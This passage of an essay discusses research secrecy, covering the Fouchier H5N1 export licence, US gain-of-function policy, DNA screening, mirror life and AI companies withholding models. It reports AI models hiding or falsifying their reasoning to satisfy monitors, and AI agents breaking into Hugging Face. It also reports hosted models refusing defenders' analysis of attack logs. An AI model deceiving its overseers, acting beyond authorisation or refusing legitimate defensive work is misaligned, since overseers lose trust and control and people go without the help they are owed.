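The American board could only give advice, but the Dutch government claimed a legal power to stop Fouchier. In a letter to parliament on 7 March 2012, the health minister, Edith Schippers, said that anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union needed an export permit (CIDRAP, *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, 2012). According to slides on the affair from UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the American debate had surprised the Dutch government, which saw the export permit as the only instrument available.

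Fouchier at first refused to apply because he did not want to create a precedent. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," he told CIDRAP (*Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). He eventually applied under protest. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) says that he otherwise risked up to six years in prison and a fine equal to about $102,000. The government granted the licence in late April and kept nothing out of the paper.

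Fouchier's employer then challenged the licence requirement itself in court. The rules exempted fundamental research, and the two sides disagreed about whether the exemption covered work like his. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that, under the ruling, later Dutch studies of the same kind would also need a licence. But in mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the decision, holding that the lower court should never have heard the case because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received one.

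Dutch scientists were therefore in much the same position as American ones after the *Progressive* case. The lower court's ruling no longer counted, but no higher court had said that the government was wrong. A virologist with a similar paper still had to either ask permission or risk prosecution, and the scientist who had asked had lost his chance of a ruling by doing so.

### How a virus differs from a bomb

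The two flu papers came from teams on different continents that independently reached similar results at about the same time, so hiding one paper would not have kept the finding from a competent laboratory for long. The scientists of 1945 would have recognised this argument, but they had the Soviet Union in mind, which had its own first-rate physicists. A small group of terrorists is unlikely to discover anything new in virology and would have to rely on published work, so secrecy could in principle delay such a group for longer than it could delay a government.

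A published paper could help a group make a biological weapon only if the group were able to use it. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it tried and failed to make effective biological weapons in the early 1990s, probably in part because it lacked tacit knowledge. This is encouraging, although one failure thirty years ago is weak evidence of what people could do with today's equipment and software.

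The postwar complaint that secrecy weakens the country's defence applies more strongly to disease than it did to bombs. The government could give clearances to the few people who needed to know a bomb's dimensions, but thousands of doctors, vets and vaccine developers in many countries may need to know how a virus is changing. Most of them could never get a clearance. In a 2006 study of biological threats, another committee of the National Academies called continuing scientific advances essential to countering terrorism.

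Other parts of the atomic argument no longer apply. Truman wanted time to negotiate with a few other governments. A government cannot negotiate with a group it has not identified, so it has to use the time for something else, such as developing vaccines.

Controlling materials, the alternative that opponents of atomic secrecy proposed, is also much harder with a virus, because a virus copies itself and requires no large plant. In the formula delay = *f* − *m*, the time *m* needed to acquire materials and skill has become shorter for many well-trained teams, so each month that a fact stays hidden is more likely to add to the delay. The case for restriction is therefore stronger for viruses than for reactors, provided that the result is hard to find.

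### From limits on publishing to limits on funding

Governments have shifted from restricting papers to restricting experiments. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new funding for some experiments, known as gain-of-function research, that might make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. The government replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017.

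In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the rules for dual-use research with those for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The combined policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The replacement came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026.

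The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Its seven categories are close to those of the Fink report, except that it replaces turning an agent into a weapon with recreating an extinct or eradicated one. Fink's committee wanted these experiments reviewed, but the 2026 policy denies them federal funding if they have a substantial risk of producing one of the listed outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

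A project that might fall into the banned class must go to a new independent board, which should give its advice within 90 days. Researchers who find that their work has become dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. They and their institutions can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years if they break the rules. The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern or with certain foreign institutions and individuals abroad.

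| Measure | Effect on publishing | Effect on funding or doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| US board's first advice, 2011 | Asked two journals to leave out methods and data | None |
| Researchers' pause, 2012 | None | Stopped one type of experiment by agreement |
| Dutch licence, 2012 | Required permission, with criminal penalties | None |
| US funding pause, 2014 | None | Stopped new federal money for some experiments |
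| US policy of 2024 | Indirect, through plans agreed with funders | Would have required review of some federally funded work |
| US policy of 2026 | Suggests that journals consider stricter review | Bans federal money for one class of research |

Officials have several reasons to prefer reviewing an experiment before it begins to restricting its publication afterward. Early review takes place before colleagues have heard the result. It can also prevent an accident, which secrecy cannot do, since a virus can escape just as easily from a laboratory that publishes nothing. Governments also have much more legal freedom to decide what research to fund than to stop a paper, which may require them to defend a prior restraint in court.

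Banning research loses more knowledge than banning publication, because a few cleared scientists can still use a secret finding to design a vaccine. Infectious disease experts made this objection in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), arguing that the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, but a basic discovery may come years before anyone knows which product it will lead to.

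Funding rules also bind only institutions that take federal money. The policy states that a complete ban would need action by Congress. A company without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, whereas the Atomic Energy Act covered private scientists from the start. Universities with federal life sciences grants must at least report any dangerous work that other sponsors pay for.

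The government has not entirely given up on controlling information, either. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's summary, says that the policy is not meant to impede the publication of basic or applied research. But the policy's full text counts an "information hazard" among the possible serious consequences of an experiment, and it allows funders to make grants conditional on terms for sharing information. It also tells institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security. This instruction may refer only to their compliance reports, but the wording does not limit it to them. An agency that used such terms to withhold an unclassified paper would have trouble reconciling its decision with NSDD-189.

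Vague wording is the main complaint so far. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules fear the text will confuse people about what the government will fund. In September, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt objective criteria for the banned class. The agencies have until January 2027 to issue all their guidance, and the 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous projects continues until then.

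The NIH is also rewriting the laboratory safety guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. In August, NIH (2026) issued a draft that would extend them from genetic engineering to all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

### A paper with some of its data held back

Synthetic DNA is one material in biology that governments can try to control. Many laboratories order it from specialist companies, and most large suppliers check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and several screening organisations found that AI protein-design software could alter dangerous proteins enough for some screening programs to miss many of them. The team worked only on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

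The researchers warned the screening organisations and helped improve the programs before they published. The improved versions caught about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The paper describes the weakness and the repair, but the most sensitive data are released only to vetted users under conditions, an arrangement called managed access. A non-profit organisation in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, checks who applicants are and why they want the data, and applies stricter rules to the more hazardous files.

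The NSABB had wanted a similar managed-access arrangement for the flu papers in 2011, but no organisation existed to run it. The screening data were also easier to handle, because far fewer people need them than need to recognise a changing flu virus. Managed access still lets a private body decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, and an applicant it turns down may have nowhere to appeal. Other scientists can also repeat the work with similar software, so the arrangement protects the data only while that remains difficult.

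Better screening does not help if a company chooses not to screen. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined others in signing an open letter that asked lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping (Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)). They warned that a lack of knowledge has kept attackers from obtaining biological weapons, and that AI might weaken this barrier. The new funding policy does not restrict purely computational design of biological agents unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, but it sets up a group of agencies to monitor such work.

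The federal screening standard is due to change on 13 October 2026 from checking whether a sequence resembles a known danger to checking what the sequence does. The 2025 study suggested that this kind of change was necessary. But eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not yet issued the guidance it had promised.

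### Should anyone make mirror organisms?

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. Proteins, for example, are made of "left-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. Nobody has made one, but in 2019 the National Science Foundation awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million for work towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

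In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of those found in nature, unless new evidence showed that they were safe. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria. The natural enemies of ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack them. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several members of the group had once considered mirror organisms a long-term scientific goal but changed their minds after analysing the danger. They estimated that the technology was at least a decade away.

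The group published its reasoning about mirror bacteria in a 299-page technical report. Szilard, by contrast, had tried in 1939 to keep the danger of a nuclear chain reaction quiet. An open warning can attract people who might misuse the information, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard, but this risk was fairly small because nobody could yet build the bacteria. Funders and young researchers also needed to know why they should avoid the field. The group's proposals, listed in a slide summary from the National Academies, include transparent research into the risks, as long as it brings nobody closer to making mirror bacteria.

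The case for banning the creation of mirror life is unusually strong because a ban would sacrifice little. Drug developers want individual mirror molecules, which the body breaks down more slowly than ordinary ones, and they do not need a living mirror cell to get them. The synthetic biologist John Glass said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (*Nature*, 2025, quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

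The size of the danger is much less certain, since nobody has observed a mirror organism. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article from kz24.news, British government advisers pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape immunity but could also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. The feared catastrophe is inferred from separate experiments, which is a fair reason for doubt. But because so little would be lost by waiting, that doubt is a better reason to study the risk than to make the organism.

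A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms among the experiments the government will not fund. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that the government should go further and start on legislation and treaties now, because both take years. They treat medical countermeasures only as a limited fallback.

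A ban on making a mirror cell still leaves open how early researchers should stop. Some tools that would make mirror drugs cheaper to produce would also be steps towards a mirror cell, and the 2024 group suggested that governments consider rules for these tools as well. Regulators may act too late if they restrict only the last step, but restricting the first steps will obstruct drug research that nobody considers dangerous. Manley's reviewers had the same problem when they decided how much related information to withhold along with an atomic secret.

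## Withholding powerful AI models

AI companies now face much the same choice biologists faced over the flu papers, and so far they have usually made it themselves. The Atomic Energy Act makes bomb data secret from the moment it exists, but American law does not do this for privately trained AI models. The government became more involved in June 2026. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reported that OpenAI initially shared its GPT-5.6 model with only a small group of partners because the Trump administration had asked it to. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) noted that Anthropic had shut off some of its models entirely, saying it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals.

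### What a developer can keep back

A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Its developer can withhold the weights, the code, the paper explaining the method, some of the model's capabilities, or the news that the model exists. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, pointed out that these help different people. A new scientific idea is most useful to strong research groups that could not quite find it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since experts can write their own from the paper. Weights help anyone who could not afford to train the model.

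A developer can withhold a single capability because most users never receive the model's weights. They send requests over the internet to a model on the company's computers, and the company can make the model refuse some requests. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5.2 had fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offered it mainly to organisations that had passed its checks.

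The existence of a model is harder to hide, because many employees know about it. Late in November rumours spread that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought they were probably overblown. Even a false rumour like this can cause trouble, since rivals may start looking for the same method, a kind of danger Bostrom called an idea hazard.

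### Misuse, unreliability and profit

A company may withhold a model because it fears that customers will misuse it, because the model does things nobody asked for, or because rivals would copy it. Vetting customers is a reasonable answer to misuse, but it does not help with a model that acts outside its instructions, which can do damage even if the company never releases it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that the main driver of the break-in was an internal OpenAI research model, which the company was testing with reduced safeguards and had never released.

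Commercial motives are hard to separate from the others. When OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in 2023, it left out the model's size, training data and training method, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. Commey observes that a company selling access to a model keeps the income whether or not withholding the weights makes anyone safer. It may therefore withhold more than is good for the public. A company may also release too much, if it gives away weights to undercut a competitor and others are harmed by the misuse.

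### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news stories, so it published a paper and a small version but held back the larger ones. It then released those in stages, the largest 264 days after the announcement. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, where a person who finds a flaw in a program customarily tells the manufacturer first and the public later.

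Many researchers objected. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, at first said that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a similar model in full, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that researchers needed the tools to guard against them. A team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to write fake news, so that others could study the threat and train software to detect it. The team released the code and at first sent the weights of the larger versions to researchers who asked by email, then published them several months later.

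Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made their own version of GPT-2 and published it while OpenAI was still holding back the original. They wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same and that partial publication was therefore futile.

The students showed that withholding would not stop a competent team for long. But someone who wants to post fake reviews probably lacks the students' training, and could not have used a copy of the model until somebody like them published one. One refusal was enough to undo a voluntary plan, as it had been with Gilmore and the encryption paper.

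OpenAI said in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that the model was never very dangerous. The company concluded that it should control access more tightly. In 2020 it offered the next model, GPT-3, only as a hosted service, and it did not publish the weights of another large language model until 2025.

### Why software security is a poor guide

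Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed too much from computer security. They proposed comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

An attacker gains little from a paper if he would have learned its contents anyway, through his own work or from other attackers, or if he lacks the means to use them. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the range of ability in between, where people can apply a result but could not have discovered it.

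Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it and more people then work on a solution. But this is only useful if a good solution exists and can reach the people who need it, which varies greatly between fields.

| Published knowledge | Is there a good defence? | How does the defence spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Yes, often within weeks | Often by automatic update |
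| How to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key (published in 2003) | Only replacing the whole lock system | By hand, building by building |
| How to make a virus that has no vaccine | No | – |
| How to enrich uranium (in the 1960s) | No | – |
| How to imitate a person's voice | Partly, with detection software | At high cost, and perhaps by monitoring phone calls |

Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, at least after the manufacturer has had time to repair it, because attackers might well have found the flaw themselves and the repair removes it completely. People who misuse AI often exploit ordinary social habits instead. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software update cannot change.

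Software that detects fake articles is only a partial defense. When the Grover team used its detector to filter out the fake articles that were easiest to spot, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them. An attacker who has the detector can do the same filtering.

Researchers often defend publication by arguing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument when weighing whether to publish, because if everyone relies on it, everyone publishes. They think a researcher should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for a field that can agree on a policy, but it is less useful to a single company estimating how much delay it can achieve by withholding a model, since that depends on what its competitors release.

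They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases. The framework leaves out all benefits of openness other than security, such as faster research, so a result could fail their test and still be worth publishing. It also gives no way of measuring most of the quantities it lists.

### The restricted releases of 2026

By 2026 AI companies were particularly worried about hacking, a misuse that software fixes can counter. Telling defenders first therefore suits today's models better than it suited GPT-2, provided that defenders can fix flaws about as fast as the models find them.

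In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected organisations working on cybersecurity, which could use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. *AI 162: Visions of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the model was expensive to run and that this might also be holding back a wider release, though it added that Anthropic could charge an appropriate price and see who paid.

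OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September 2026, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. *Path to Astra*, a post by OpenAI, placed the model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the company's own safety rules and higher than any of its earlier models had reached. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to give the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Both companies used managed access, but Anthropic restricted a whole model rather than certain uses of one, as OpenAI did.

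At the end of September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI also stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to unauthorised behaviour by the model, so the main concern was reliability. About seven weeks later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the problem the company had fixed by then.

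On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a broader slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not yet strong enough. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January.

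Delaying training differs from withholding a model because there is no model yet to steal or misuse. Anthropic wanted to use the time partly to protect its weights better. Security matters to any policy of withholding, since a thief who copies the weights can use the model without the developer's conditions. Amodei called delaying launches costly. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when trading opened after the announcement, Nolan reported, so investors do not seem to have expected much commercial harm.

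*Scoop* (Mills 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, described a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Some employees thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. The sources said the strongest internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave false accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

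Internal use keeps a model away from malicious customers, but the company may still be unable to control it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use also lets the company alone decide what the model is for, which is one of the main things supporters of open weights object to.

### The case for and against open weights

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for openness in a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, when Meta published the weights of its Llama 3.1 models. He said open models would be safer because many people could examine them, and that they would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also doubted that withholding models would keep them from a hostile government, since a spy could carry a stolen model out on a small storage device. The case of Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets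 to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project, supports this last point.

Zuckerberg acknowledged that openness was also good for Meta's business. Customers get a model that nobody can withdraw or change without their consent, and they can keep private data on their own machines. Scientists can repeat an experiment on the same model years later and study how its internal parts produce an answer, which a hosted service rarely allows.

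The argument from scrutiny is weaker for weights than for ordinary software. A programmer can find mistakes in a program by reading it, but nobody can yet read a model's billions of numbers that way, so outsiders mostly have to test the model. The argument about power also depends on who can run the model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It recommended running the model on at least 64 specialised processors, which a national laboratory can obtain more easily than a small hospital can.

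The response to the Hugging Face attack gives the defenders of openness a better example. The company's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models over the internet, but these refused because the requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, so the evidence never left the company. Commey is careful about how much to infer from this, since nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse legitimate defenders or how quickly a company could have lifted the block. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted model of their own as a fallback, and did not ask hosted services to drop their safeguards.

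OpenAI explained the main objection to open weights when it released some itself in August 2025. Once people have downloaded a model, determined attackers can retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer can neither add new protections nor revoke access. A company that discovers a dangerous use of a hosted model can block it for everyone the same day, but a fix for an open model reaches only the copies whose holders install it.

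OpenAI still published the models, called gpt-oss, after retraining them as an attacker might and testing the result. Its objection therefore applies only to models above a certain level of danger. Anthropic similarly holds that safeguards and security should become stricter as models become more capable. Open-weight supporters can accept such a threshold in principle, but they may not trust a company that sells hosted access to set it.

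### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its tests from January to September 2025. On these figures, open-weight models would match a closed model released in January between four and seven months later, and withholding the closed model's weights would delay people's access to a model of equal ability only until then.

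Commey points out that the earlier range in the AISI estimate comes from internal tests without a public breakdown by model, and that the evidence on long attacks covers only a handful of simulated networks. But the institute found that open models could be much cheaper to use. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 at advertised prices with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford many more attempts may not need the best model.

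Comparing release dates understates how far behind open models are if companies hold stronger models internally. According to Mills, both Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. If a company uses a model in secret for six months before releasing it, and an open equivalent appears five months after that release, outsiders have waited eleven months for the open model.

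The gap may also depend on what the leading companies release. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, so releasing a hosted model gives competitors something to learn from. Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models* reported, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Z.AI had missed the planned launch of GLM-5.5 partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. New American limits on renting computing power abroad, in force since 19 November, could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expected its usual six months between major models to become a year or more if it lost all access to foreign computers. If these reports are right, the gap in 2027 may be longer than the four months Epoch measured in May.

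### Whom does withholding delay?

Some people may have to wait longer than others, which a general lag does not show. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the weights, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program has to wait for a public release. Commey's mathematical model of this problem has three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easily available; and defenders spread across many organisations.

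Suppose that a developer withholds a model. In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each have a constant chance per unit of time of obtaining an adequate substitute, by theft, distillation, a rival's release or some other route. If a group's rate is *λ* per year, its average wait is 1/*λ* years, and

chance of having a substitute after *t* years = 1 − e^(−*λt*)

Immediate release raises that chance to 1, which adds *q*·e^(−*λt*) to what the group can do, where *q* measures how useful the model is to the group. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates over one year, 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, and is based on the assumption that opportunistic attackers have no other source.

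| Group | Chance of a substitute if the developer withholds | Added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0% | 100 points |

On these numbers, withholding gives sophisticated adversaries a head start over defenders. Commey proves that this happens exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. If defenders are faster, withholding favours them. The result does not settle the case for release because, as the last row shows, the people who gain most from release may be petty criminals.

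Commey also calculates whether giving selected defenders early access is likely to help. They have to put protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If they do so at a rate of *p* per year, the adversary's rate is *s*, and the period of early access lasts *w* years, then

chance of success = *p*/(*p* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*p* + *s*)*w*))

With Commey's baseline rates (*p* = 2.5 and *s* = 0.95), a year of early access succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. If adversaries needed only five months on average, roughly the lag that AISI found for open models, the chance would fall to about 51 per cent. If defenders took two years on average and adversaries three months, the chance would be 11 per cent, and a longer head start would hardly improve it. A programme like the one for Mythos Preview therefore depends heavily on how fast its members repair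 their software, because access alone does not protect them.

Commey scores each policy by combining the benefits of wider access, the harm from attacks, and a one-off penalty for releasing weights, which nobody can recall. In the baseline case, the best policy is early access for defenders followed by release with safeguards, which scores −1.07. Immediate release with safeguards scores −1.11, permanent controlled access −1.46, and release with minimal safeguards −1.96. Safeguards help in this model because they deter most casual attackers, although experts can remove them.

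Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and minimal safeguards in 7 per cent. Commey chose the ranges rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access did best in 32 per cent of cases, almost level with safeguarded open weights.

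The ranking also depends heavily on assumed benefits. Commey assigns open weights with safeguards a yearly benefit of 0.34, against 0.08 for controlled access. Over time that difference adds up to about 0.74 points, more than twice the 0.35-point lead that open weights have over controlled access in the baseline. Without it, controlled access would score higher. The model therefore gives readers who already doubt that open weights do much good no reason to change their minds.

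Another assumption, which favours control, is that opportunistic misuse under controlled access stays at 4 per cent of its open-release level for ever. That would be surprising if other companies published comparable weights within months, because petty criminals could download them. The model also treats the waiting times of different groups as independent, although a rival's open release would reach every group at once. The model is most useful as a list of what a company should measure before it claims that withholding a model gains time. The most important item is how long each group would have to wait, which Commey notes nobody has yet measured.

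### Secrecy about the research itself

Postwar physicists complained that secrecy hid results other scientists could have used. AI companies now hide such results without any legal order, publishing little about how they train their best models. A competitor may waste months on an approach that another company has already found useless, and a university researcher may not know that the problem she is studying has a solution. Academics working on public-key cryptography in the 1970s were in the same position because GCHQ had kept its work secret.

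Company secrecy is less severe than secrecy law in that an outsider who independently discovers a company's unpublished method can normally publish it, while a private physicist who discovered Restricted Data could face prison. Companies can also repeat Admiral Inman's point that academics already tolerate trade secrets, although ordinary trade secrets do not usually concern products that their own makers describe as a danger to the public.

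Mathematics illustrates what outsiders can and cannot check when a company withholds a model. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers posed more than 150 years ago, with the help of a research version of Claude that the company had not released.

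A mathematician can check such a proof without seeing the model, because a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it. In this respect OpenAI shared far more than GCHQ did. But the manuscripts alone do not show how capable the model is, because that depends on how many problems it tried, how much computing it used and how much people helped. To take two hypothetical totals, 722 successes would be astonishing if it had attempted 1,000 problems, but if it had attempted 100,000, it would have failed more than 99 per cent of the time. Other researchers also cannot ask the model their own questions, so OpenAI's staff decide which parts of mathematics benefit first.

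Safety claims are harder to check than proofs. Outsiders have no equivalent of Lean for checking a company's claim that a model is too dangerous to release, or that it has fixed the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe noted in 2020 that open research lets the public see what laboratories are working on, which the public needs in order to hold them to account. Publishing a model's weights would allow independent tests but would also release whatever the company was worried about. Nolan reports that Amodei favours putting outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. They would see secret evidence, as the Corson panel did, and would need the same freedom to contradict their hosts in public.

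## Proposals to restrict AI research by law

Some researchers who fear advanced AI have asked whether Congress should pass a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Such a law could stop other people from discovering and publishing a company's training methods, which the company cannot do by keeping them secret. So far the American government has instead used export law, and has applied it to AI models rather than research. It issued a rule in January 2025 and withdrew it four months later. In June 2026 it issued an order that took two of Anthropic's models offline for almost three weeks.

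### The case for classifying AI research

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two kinds of law. A licensing law would require developers to get government approval before training a powerful model, publishing its weights or selling access to it. Under a classification law, Congress would let certain agencies make types of AI research secret, including work by private scientists. Anyone who published it would face penalties like those for disclosing other classified information. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI more capable than people could be catastrophic.

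Supporters of these restrictions compare computer chips to uranium and new algorithms to nuclear science. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and a published algorithm can undo some of the effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train and that export controls hold a rival country to 25,000. If an American laboratory publishes a method that cuts the requirement by three-quarters, the rival can train the model. But American universities and small companies are also short of chips, so they would lose a great deal if the method were kept secret. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have also published efficient training methods, which no American law could have kept secret.

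Another common worry is theft of model weights or methods. Classification usually brings background checks and guarded buildings, which would make theft harder. But a government could require the same precautions for a company's most dangerous files without forbidding anyone to publish, so the risk of theft is a better argument for security rules than for limits on publication.

Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have worked indirectly, since there are no widely publicised reports of a group outside government acquiring a nuclear weapon. The difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium could explain this equally well. Mark and Scher admit that AI research has much lower physical barriers, and conclude that it needs robust secrecy. Their reasoning is partly sound, because hiding a fact delays a rival longer when the rival needs little else. But low barriers also make secrecy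 harder to enforce. Even people with clearances leak secrets, as Jack Teixeira of the Air National Guard did in 2023 when he posted secret documents in an online chat group. An AI researcher with no clearance could discover a secret method on a home computer and share it worldwide the same evening.

### Papers, code and weights

Mark and Scher expect American courts to treat the products of AI research differently depending on whether people use them to communicate. The table lists Mark and Scher's distinctions.

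| What the government restricts | How people use it | Likely First Amendment protection |
|---|---|---|
| A research paper | Other researchers read and criticise it | Strongest for university work, perhaps weaker for company work |
| Training code | Programmers read it and computers run it | Some, though courts also consider what the code does |
| Model weights | Computers run them, but nobody can read them as text | Probably none |
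| A hosted model's answers | Users read and share them | Probably protected as the speech of the person using the model |

They compare weights to object code, which, in their reading, the *Bernstein* panel left unprotected. No court has settled whether the First Amendment protects weights, and the comparison is open to challenge. A digital recording of a song is also a long list of numbers that nobody reads, yet the First Amendment protects music. A government lawyer could answer that a musician chose what the recording expresses, while nobody chose the individual numbers in a model.

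A ban on publishing a classified AI paper would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to prove the kind of irreparable damage that Justice Stewart described in the Pentagon Papers case. In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to the destruction hydrogen bombs had caused in tests. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allows such a restraint on the basis of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

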